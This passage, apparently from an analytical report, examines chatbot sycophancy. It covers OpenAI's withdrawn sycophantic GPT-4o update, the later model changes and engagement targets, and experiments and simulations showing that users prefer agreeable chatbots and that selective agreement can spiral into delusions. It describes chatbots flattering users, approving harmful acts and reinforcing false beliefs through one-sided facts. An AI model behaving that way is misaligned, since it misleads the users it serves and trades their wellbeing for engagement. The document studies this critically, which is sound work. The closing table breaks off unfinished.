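Another puzzle is why test users preferred HH when so many people hated it after its release. People who complain online may not be typical. Praise that pleases someone in one reply may annoy them by the twentieth, and test users had not seen the viral screenshots that drew attention to it. It is also possible that many users liked HH while many others disliked it. If, of every 100 users, HH brought back 2 who would otherwise have stayed away and drove off 1.5 who would otherwise have returned, the return rate would rise by half a percentage point. But among the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, 7.5 million would have been driven away.

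OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so nobody learned whether the people who liked it would have kept coming back for months. The episode is reasonable evidence that a sycophantic version can win a short retention test, but poor evidence of how many users OpenAI would have lost by choosing a version that challenged them more.

### The cause and the promised rules

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later it added that the update had combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Times gives a simpler account, in which teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given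 too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote instead that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. All of these causes could have contributed. OpenAI could separate their effects by training a version with each of the eight combinations of the three changes and testing each version with both the old and new system prompts, but it has published no such comparison.

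OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to change how it approves new versions. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In future, problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could also block a release, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. This rule might have stopped HH, but OpenAI did not specify how uneasy testers would have to be to block a release.

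Two of OpenAI's other promises also have weaknesses. OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some versions before release, but volunteers probably like ChatGPT more than most users do. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch praise that users grow tired of, but the man with the encryption formula could stay satisfied for months, until he gets a reply from the security agency.

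Georgetown Law noted that, by July 2025, OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It is mildly encouraging that in June 2025 OpenAI was willing to withdraw a new version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after release because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. But OpenAI did not explain what the flags were for, and a content filter may not detect flattery.

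### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. The Times reports that GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, and many users protested. Within days Altman restored it for paying customers and said that OpenAI would track its use before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

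Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. GPT-5 also replaced a menu of models with a single system that switched between them automatically, which could annoy people who had never wanted flattery. OpenAI (2026) later said that subscribers had asked for more time to move creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. GPT-4o was both warm and sycophantic, so we cannot tell from its users' complaints which of the two qualities they missed.

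OpenAI's safety team then analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, about twice as many as showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Emotionally attached users presumably return often, so OpenAI may lose visits by helping them depend less on ChatGPT.

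In October OpenAI tightened its rules on delusions while allowing more warmth. It updated GPT-5 on 3 October to recognise distress more reliably. By mid-October, Altman was saying that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". On 27 October the company added guidance on delusions and mania to its public rules, under which the model should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false ideas. The same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's own standards.

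The two changes are compatible. But Altman announced the return of warmth about two weeks before OpenAI published these results, and outsiders could not check his assurance at the time.

### Code Orange

That October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

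This is the closest thing in the evidence to a senior manager acknowledging the trade-off. Turley was not necessarily asking for more sycophancy, because a company can also gain daily users with faster replies, new features or a friendlier tone. The Times does not describe how staff were to reach the target, and it published no data behind his judgement. If daily use was weak, people may have been leaving because a rival had improved, they disliked the automatic switching, or GPT-5 challenged them.

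The target itself suggests that growth was slowing. ChatGPT had gone from 500 million weekly users in late April to 800 million in October, which is about 8% a month. A 5% rise over the last two or three months of the year would be much slower, unless OpenAI meant 5% on top of the growth it already expected. (Daily and weekly users can grow at different rates, so this comparison is rough.)

Altman sent a separate "code red" memo at the start of December. He told staff that ChatGPT was at a critical point and that they would work on its speed, reliability and personalisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reached the 5% goal. It missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscriber cancellations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own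 User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Journal's sources blamed missed sales targets in 2026 on rivals, particularly Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, and none of these reports isolates the effect of a less agreeable chatbot.

### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business customers could use it inside their own customised chatbots until April. Its public reasons were that newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which it had developed partly in response to the August protests, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

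OpenAI also had a reason it left out of the announcement. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models, according to To Vima, which republished the article.

The 0.1% figure understates how much some people wanted to keep GPT-4o. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty subscribed (a made-up figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the number of GPT-4o users at about 100,000, while the Journal said it could be several hundred thousand.

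Some users fought to keep GPT-4o. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said the chat was receiving thousands of messages about it. Other users tried to build their own version using the model, which OpenAI still offered to software developers. If they succeeded, they could keep GPT-4o's manner but would presumably lose ChatGPT's safeguards, such as reminders to take a break.

The decision probably cost OpenAI little. If 100,000 people paying $20 a month had cancelled, the company would have lost $24 million a year, about a fortieth of what its adverts were earning by that August. GPT-4o had once been far more valuable. The Decoder, summarising the Journal, writes that OpenAI credited it with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. It is unclear how much of that growth came from sycophancy, because ChatGPT also gained a new voice mode and other features in those years. OpenAI retired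 the model after most users had moved on, so the retirement is weak evidence that it would accept a large loss of users to make ChatGPT safer.

### Changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting how ChatGPT talks. GPT-5.1 had promised warmer answers in November 2025, as 9to5Mac recounts, and the release notes list further changes in the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change that OpenAI announced |
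|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at fitting its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overlong replies |

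Teasers invite users to send another message, so OpenAI may have given up some engagement by cutting them in March, though people who found them irritating may have become more likely to return. The notes don't include figures for how often any of these versions contradicted a user.

In August, OpenAI said in *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026) that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for subscribers, would offer useful corrections when simply agreeing would not help. That month it also revised its public rules to clarify how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

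In October OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends, which cites a Wall Street Journal article. This is OpenAI's own result, and Digital Trends does not describe how it was tested. A long conversation can still contain plenty of sycophancy after such a reduction. Suppose the share of sycophantic replies fell from 15% to 5%, and each reply carried the same independent risk. The chance of at least one sycophantic reply in a conversation with twenty replies would fall only from 96% to 64%.

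On 29 October, OpenAI announced another change, to make GPT-6 more concise and "reduce overly flattering language". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement. The change applied to the free tier, the Go subscription and people who were not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the fallback model that subscribers get after using up their messages. OpenAI did not explain why it left the main model unchanged. It may have judged that the main model was already less flattering, or it may not have wanted to unsettle its highest-paying customers.

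OpenAI published no measurements of how much flattery the update removed. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the model that free users had in August. Its replies to health questions were about 12% shorter, and its score on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The standard error for the new score was about one point, so if the old score was similarly precise, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Because OpenAI made replies shorter and less flattering in the same update, the published results cannot show which change, if either, caused the extra errors.

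## Do people prefer, and return to, a chatbot that agrees with them?

Each of OpenAI's releases changed several things at once, so its user numbers don't measure how much people value agreement. Researchers can isolate the effect of agreement by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in little else. People preferred the more sycophantic chatbot in two large sets of experiments published in 2026, but slightly preferred the less sycophantic one in a third. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different amounts of sycophancy against different alternatives.

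### Approval or condemnation

Cheng and colleagues, whose final article appeared in *Science* in March 2026, first measured how often 11 chatbots approve of what users do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also gave the chatbots 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Most replies took no clear position, and the researchers excluded them. Of the rest, 47% approved of the act.

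They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people read a dilemma adapted from the forum and imagined they had written it. Each person saw one reply, which either defended the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the other, a live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards everyone answered questions on seven-point scales.

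| Effect of the sycophantic version, in points out of 7 | First reading experiment | Second reading experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. In the live experiment, they rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher. Cheng and colleagues looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply. People rated a reply lower when told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but they were no less likely to be swayed by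 it.

The article says that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement", but the experiments did not measure engagement. Participants had a single conversation with the chatbot, in a survey that paid them a few dollars, and then said how likely they were to use it again for similar questions.

The preference is also hard to interpret because people may have disliked the critical chatbot for treating them unfairly. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone who had behaved well could spend eight turns with a chatbot that condemned them. This probably happened often, because the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict.

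People did not prefer the sycophantic reply only because the criticism was unfair. In the reading experiments, the criticism had some basis because forum users had already judged the behaviour to be wrong, yet people still rated the sycophantic reply higher. But few companies would consider releasing a chatbot that condemns everyone, so the size of these effects is little guide to what a company would lose by making its chatbot more balanced. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

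### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on personal dilemmas, involving 3,075 people in the United States. Every experiment that used a chatbot included a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views. Two of the studies added a challenging chatbot, which questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to validate people even when not instructed to, so the researchers used a second pass through a model to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

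In Study 5, 500 people described a situation they wanted advice on and spent three turns with each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The other two got about 25% and 20%, judging from the test statistic Ibrahim and colleagues report. The order in which people tried the chatbots had no detectable effect.

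People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

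People's preference for a chatbot that agrees with them differs from what they say they want from one. In Study 1, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them. People wanted much more understanding and encouragement from friends and family than from an AI, but valued practical information from the two about equally. In Study 2, another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for encouragement. For information, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily have been due to chance. A company that only asked its customers whether they wanted a chatbot to comfort them would probably underestimate how much they would like it.

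A weakness of Study 5 is that three turns barely give someone time to explain a dilemma. A chatbot that objects that early knows little about the situation, so its objections may be poor. With more time, it might find a problem the user had missed and earn some respect for it. Even so, 45% of people preferred one of the other chatbots after only three turns, so a sycophantic default is not the best fit for a substantial group of users.

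### Three weeks of advice

Study 4 tested whether people enjoy a sycophantic chatbot at first but soon tire of it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each lasting between 7 and 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics designed to elicit bad advice from a chatbot, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

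Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not tire of it over the three weeks. They felt better understood throughout than users of the other two chatbots, and this feeling grew even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful and said they were more likely to act on the advice. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

Each week, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned chatbot and from friends and family. People favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The gap between how well they felt understood by other people and by the chatbot was 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 with the sycophantic one.

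Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so if the chatbot was the cause, it changed how they felt about that time. Study 3 suggests a reason, because after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt that they had already talked the problem through enough.

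These effects are small, and the researchers planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so another team should replicate that result before anyone relies on it. They found no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them or on their intellectual humility. A difference of 0.19 points after three weeks could still matter if it grew over years of use or affected hundreds of millions of people.

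Ibrahim and colleagues also recorded who dropped out of Study 4. About 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. But participants were paid about $12 an hour, plus $10 for completing every session, so they had a reason to stay even if they disliked their chatbot. The result therefore doesn't show that a company could make its chatbot challenge people without losing any of them, since its users could open a rival app for free.

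The study was also too small to detect the differences companies care about. If the researchers divided their 1,400 recruits equally, each group had about 350 people. With a dropout rate of 15.7%, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2 × 0.157 × 0.843/350), or about 2.7 percentage points. A difference would have to be nearly 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company running an A/B test on hundreds of thousands of users might decide whether to release a change based on a difference of half a point. The dropout figures do show that most people will complete 12 conversations with a challenging chatbot if they are paid.

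### Thirty decisions

Results from Conlon and Schwardmann, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, look much more reassuring. Their 1,510 participants each completed 10 of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. In one task, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers would double whatever she sent, but it had a 10% chance of getting lost.

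Each person first said which way she was leaning. In some tasks she then decided alone. In others she chatted for up to four minutes before deciding, with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, which was also instructed to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons for it. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After they talked to the ordinary chatbot, this gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

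Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it mostly raised arguments for the user's side, but it also raised some for the other side. Someone who leans towards sending the stranger $2 has probably already thought of the reasons to be generous, so one mention of the risk that the money gets lost may affect her more than several compliments on her kindness.

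Compared with deciding alone, using the more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change the gap between people's choices. The extra sycophancy therefore seems to have removed most of the benefit of talking to a chatbot without making people more extreme than deciding alone would have.

After each chat, people rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again, and the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. This difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10), with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 3 points to roughly no change. The choice had a real effect for only 1% of participants, so most people had little reason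 to think hard about it.

The quality of the model mattered more to these people than sycophancy. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and people were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again. If real users respond similarly, a company could offset a modest loss of appeal by releasing a better model, although its rivals can do the same.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already provide close to the level of validation that users like best. They see this as grounds for optimism, since companies would have no reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. But companies would also have a reason not to make them less sycophantic. The experiment did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it cannot show how much less users would like one.

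### Why the results differ

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, to three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In a standard test of whether a model repeats the user's stated opinion, the objective version agreed with the user 55% of the time, the ordinary one 72% and the strongly sycophantic one 90%. They also asked the models factual questions and then pressed them to change their answers. Under this pressure, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

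In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had drafted. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They gave the ordinary and sycophantic versions similar ratings. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a moderate difference among the other three versions could have gone unnoticed, but the pattern fits the larger experiments.

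| Researchers | Versions compared | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | Approving and condemning | Said how likely they were to use it again | Approving version 0.61 points higher out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (Study 5) | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Chose one to go on talking to | 54.6% chose the sycophantic version |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, ordinary and two sycophantic versions | Rated the version they used | Objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction |
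| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Chose the same chatbot or a different one | More sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points lower |

All four results make sense if people like a chatbot more as it moves from condemning them to being as agreeable as an ordinary chatbot, but like it the same or slightly less beyond that point. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic version approved of users about as often as leading commercial chatbots did, so they compared roughly the ordinary level of agreeableness with a much lower one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary level with a higher one. If so, a company has little to gain by making its chatbot more sycophantic, but users would like the chatbot somewhat less if the company removed its existing sycophancy.

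The type of conversation may also matter, since someone who has just described how she treated her sister has more reason to want approval than someone estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake, and cite experiments in which sycophantic chatbots shifted people's political attitudes. But personal stakes cannot fully explain why the results differ, because people in Naveed and Fain's study preferred the less objective versions even when discussing plastic bans or complaining about the wrong headphones.

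The choice of comparison chatbot affects the measured harm as well as the measured preference. After Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who had received approval were less willing to make amends than people who had received condemnation. Part of that gap may be because the condemning chatbot made people feel guilty. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies asked different questions, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the effect of approval alone is smaller than the *Science* figures imply.

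People also like some parts of sycophancy more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation, based on ratings from 877 people in three samples who read a chatbot's conversations with someone else. These readers associated excitement with good qualities and obsequiousness with bad ones, and their reaction to agreement was mixed. An onlooker may dislike praise that the person receiving it would enjoy. Still, if a chatbot becomes more agreeable, flattering and excited all at once, the excitement could add to its appeal while the flattery reduces it. This may be why extra sycophancy made so little difference to Conlon and Schwardmann's participants.

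They also found that, among the parts of sycophancy they looked at, the share of arguments on the user's side best predicted how closely people stuck to their first leaning, and flattery was the worst predictor. A company could therefore remove the gushing compliments that annoy people and leave the one-sided arguments, which seem to influence decisions more and are harder to notice.

### Users who notice

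Many people do not notice sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe the sycophantic chatbot about as often as the critical one.

Users who notice a chatbot's sycophancy react in very different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and more than 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users had detected the sycophancy by presenting the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or asking the same question with a different slant.

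Many then tried to fix the problem themselves. They wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or phrased questions to hide what they hoped to hear. One user had learned to skip the compliments. Others left. A person who had been using ChatGPT to plan a start-up reported moving to Grok, xAI's rival chatbot, and was pleasantly shocked when it called an offensive joke rude. Another had stopped talking to AI about anything personal and urged other people to do the same. A third abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from flattery.

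Some users valued the same behaviour, including people dealing with trauma or isolation who said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them to recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% was negative. They counted words from lists, so a post that praised ChatGPT's kindness but complained about its flattery could be counted wrongly. The figures also describe discussion on one forum rather than ChatGPT's users in general, and they are likely to miss most people who quietly stopped using it.

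A company's retention rate can stay stable even when flattery irritates many users. Someone who skips the compliments, or writes instructions to get rid of them, still counts as retained. Someone who stops discussing personal problems but keeps using ChatGPT for spreadsheets lowers engagement without lowering retention. Only those who leave entirely count as lost users, and the company may never learn that flattery drove them away.

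### From a preference to a return visit

When people say they would use a chatbot again, that is weak evidence that they will, because saying so doesn't commit them to anything. Choosing one of three chatbots in a study is slightly more informative, because they give up the other two, but they choose within minutes of trying them and have no habits to break. Retention depends on what people do the following week, when they may have forgotten the conversation, found out that the advice was bad, or started using whatever chatbot came with their phone.

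The same clear majority preference can correspond to almost any effect on retention. In Study 5, the sycophantic chatbot got about 55% of the votes and the others got between 20% and 25% each. Suppose that 60% of people return within a week if they get their favourite style and 58% return if they don't. Replacing a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one would lower the share of people who get their favourite by about 30 percentage points, so retention would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. If only 40% of people returned when they didn't get their favourite, retention would fall by about 6 points, which the company might refuse to accept even if it would accept the smaller loss.

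Nobody appears to have published field data on how often real users returned to more and less sycophantic versions of the same chatbot. The closest evidence is a claim by OpenAI employees that HH brought users back more often each day, but the claim came without a figure, and HH also differed in ways other than sycophancy. Meta has published figures for how regularly people returned to its AI characters, but not for how much the characters agreed with them. The companies can collect such data whenever they run an A/B test, whereas university researchers usually have to pay people to come back.

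## How can agreement turn a doubtful idea into a firm false belief?

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without saying anything false, by choosing which true things to mention based on what the user already thinks.

Suppose a woman suspects that a colleague is trying to push her out, but thinks the odds are even. She tells a chatbot what she suspects and gives it a year of his emails. It quotes five curt ones. She judges that a curt email is twice as likely to come from someone who wants her gone as from someone who doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each curt email doubles her odds. Five of them raise the odds from even to 32 to 1, which is 97% confidence.

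She would be right if the chatbot had picked the emails at random. But it searched for curt ones, and a year of emails from a friendly colleague would probably contain five. If the chatbot would have produced such a list either way, she learns nothing from it, and her odds should still be 1 to 1. A random sample of five might have included three curt emails and two friendly ones. If each friendly email halves the odds, she would have ended at 2 to 1.

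### A model of the spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, puts this mistake into a simulated conversation. There are two hypotheses, such as that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous, and the first is true. The user starts at 50% on each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
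2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5. For example, a study may find no link between vaccines and autism, or a child may have a severe allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability π, its sycophancy rate, it makes the claim that most raises her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
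4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A "naive" user assumes that the chatbot always picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. Each reply therefore shifts her odds by a factor of (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, either toward the falsehood or away from it. A "catastrophic" delusional spiral occurs if she becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. This requires 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it, because 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86 while 1.5¹² is about 130.

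The chatbot has no plan to persuade her of anything. It supports whichever opinion she voices, but the more she believes the falsehood, the more often she voices it. If her confidence in the falsehood is *q*, the next reply supports it with probability π*q* + 0.4(1 − π). This table applies the model's settings to three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Next reply supports the falsehood if she is 10% confident in it | 50% confident | 90% confident |
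|---|---|---|---|
| Never sycophantic | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic 80% of the time, may invent claims | 16% | 48% | 80% |
| Sycophantic 80% of the time, true claims only | 25% | 40% | 55% |

The never-sycophantic chatbot pulls her towards the truth whatever she currently believes. The chatbot that may invent claims has a tipping point at *q* = 0.4 + 0.1/π, which is 52.5% when π is 0.8. Its replies tend to lead her back to the truth when her confidence is below this level, and further from it when her confidence is above. A run of bad luck in the first few rounds can push her past the tipping point. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, describes a similar pattern, in which sycophantic feedback above a critical threshold amplifies the user's starting view.

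Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Without sycophancy, catastrophic spirals were very rare (the settings imply fewer than 0.8% of conversations). They were significantly more common even at a rate of 0.1, and at a rate of 1 they happened in half of all conversations. At a rate of 1 the chatbot ignores the facts completely, so the hypothesis the user becomes sure of depends on what she happened to say early on.

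Some of this damage comes from the invented claims rather than the sycophancy. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero.

### Would honesty or a warning help?

When Chandra and colleagues limited the chatbot to true facts, spirals into false belief became less common, but they still rose with the sycophancy rate and were significantly above the baseline at a rate of 0.1. Only 40% of all facts support the falsehood, but a chatbot choosing between two has at least one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). It can therefore mislead the user by leaving the other fact out.

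A second remedy is to warn people. The simulated "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it picks its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth together as the conversation goes on. She has far fewer spirals than the naive user. They are significantly more common than the baseline when the rate is between 0.1 and 0.5, but decline from 0.6 upwards. When the chatbot nearly always supports what she has just said, she can tell that it is sycophantic, so she discounts its replies and her confidence stays close to 50%.

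When an informed user talked to a chatbot limited to true facts, combining the two remedies, spirals were still significantly above the baseline from a rate of 0.2 upwards. Oddly, the truthful sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous for informed users than the one that invented claims, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

The model does not let users leave, but its results suggest what might happen if they could. An informed user learns almost nothing from a chatbot she has recognised as blatantly sycophantic, so she has little reason to come back. A moderately sycophantic chatbot still gives her enough information to be worth using. If real users behaved like this, the moderately sycophantic chatbot, which does the most harm to wary users, could also retain them.

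The simulated user is perfectly rational but unusually isolated, hearing from nobody except the chatbot. She also starts at even odds, whereas most people would think a claim like "I have broken all encryption" much less likely. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer at every rate but doesn't change which chatbots do worse.

The model doesn't measure how sycophantic real chatbots are, either. Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and others that put the rate at 50–70% for leading language models. But those tests counted how often a chatbot changed its answer to a medical or mathematical question after the user objected, and it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. In the model, a rate of 0.6 puts the tipping point at about 57% confidence in the falsehood, whereas at 0.15 there is no tipping point and the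 replies tend towards the truth however confident the user is.

Knowing about sycophancy doesn't always protect real people. Chandra and colleagues describe Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling further into the false belief.

### Guessing a rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the same idea on people. In their mathematical version, the chatbot produces examples of the sort the user would expect to see if her current guess were right. Someone who gives one hypothesis a 70% chance and another 30% will, on average, see exactly the mix of examples that her own beliefs predict. Evidence that arrives as often as she expected cannot move her belief in either direction on average:

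E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ is what the user knew before talking to the chatbot and *d*₁ is the example it gave her. The average doesn't show what happens to each person. If a hundred people start at even odds between two hypotheses and keep asking for examples, about fifty will become nearly certain of one and about fifty of the other, although as a group they know no more than they did at the start.

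Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people and adapted a 1960 task by the psychologist Peter Wason. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed each person the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". Participants rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100, got another sequence, and repeated this until they had made three guesses.

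The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. One version showed sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by two". Another showed sequences that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third used a prepared list of random even numbers, and a fourth, the default, had no instructions about how to choose. All the sequences in the first three versions obeyed the true rule, so none of these chatbots had to give a false example.

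| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
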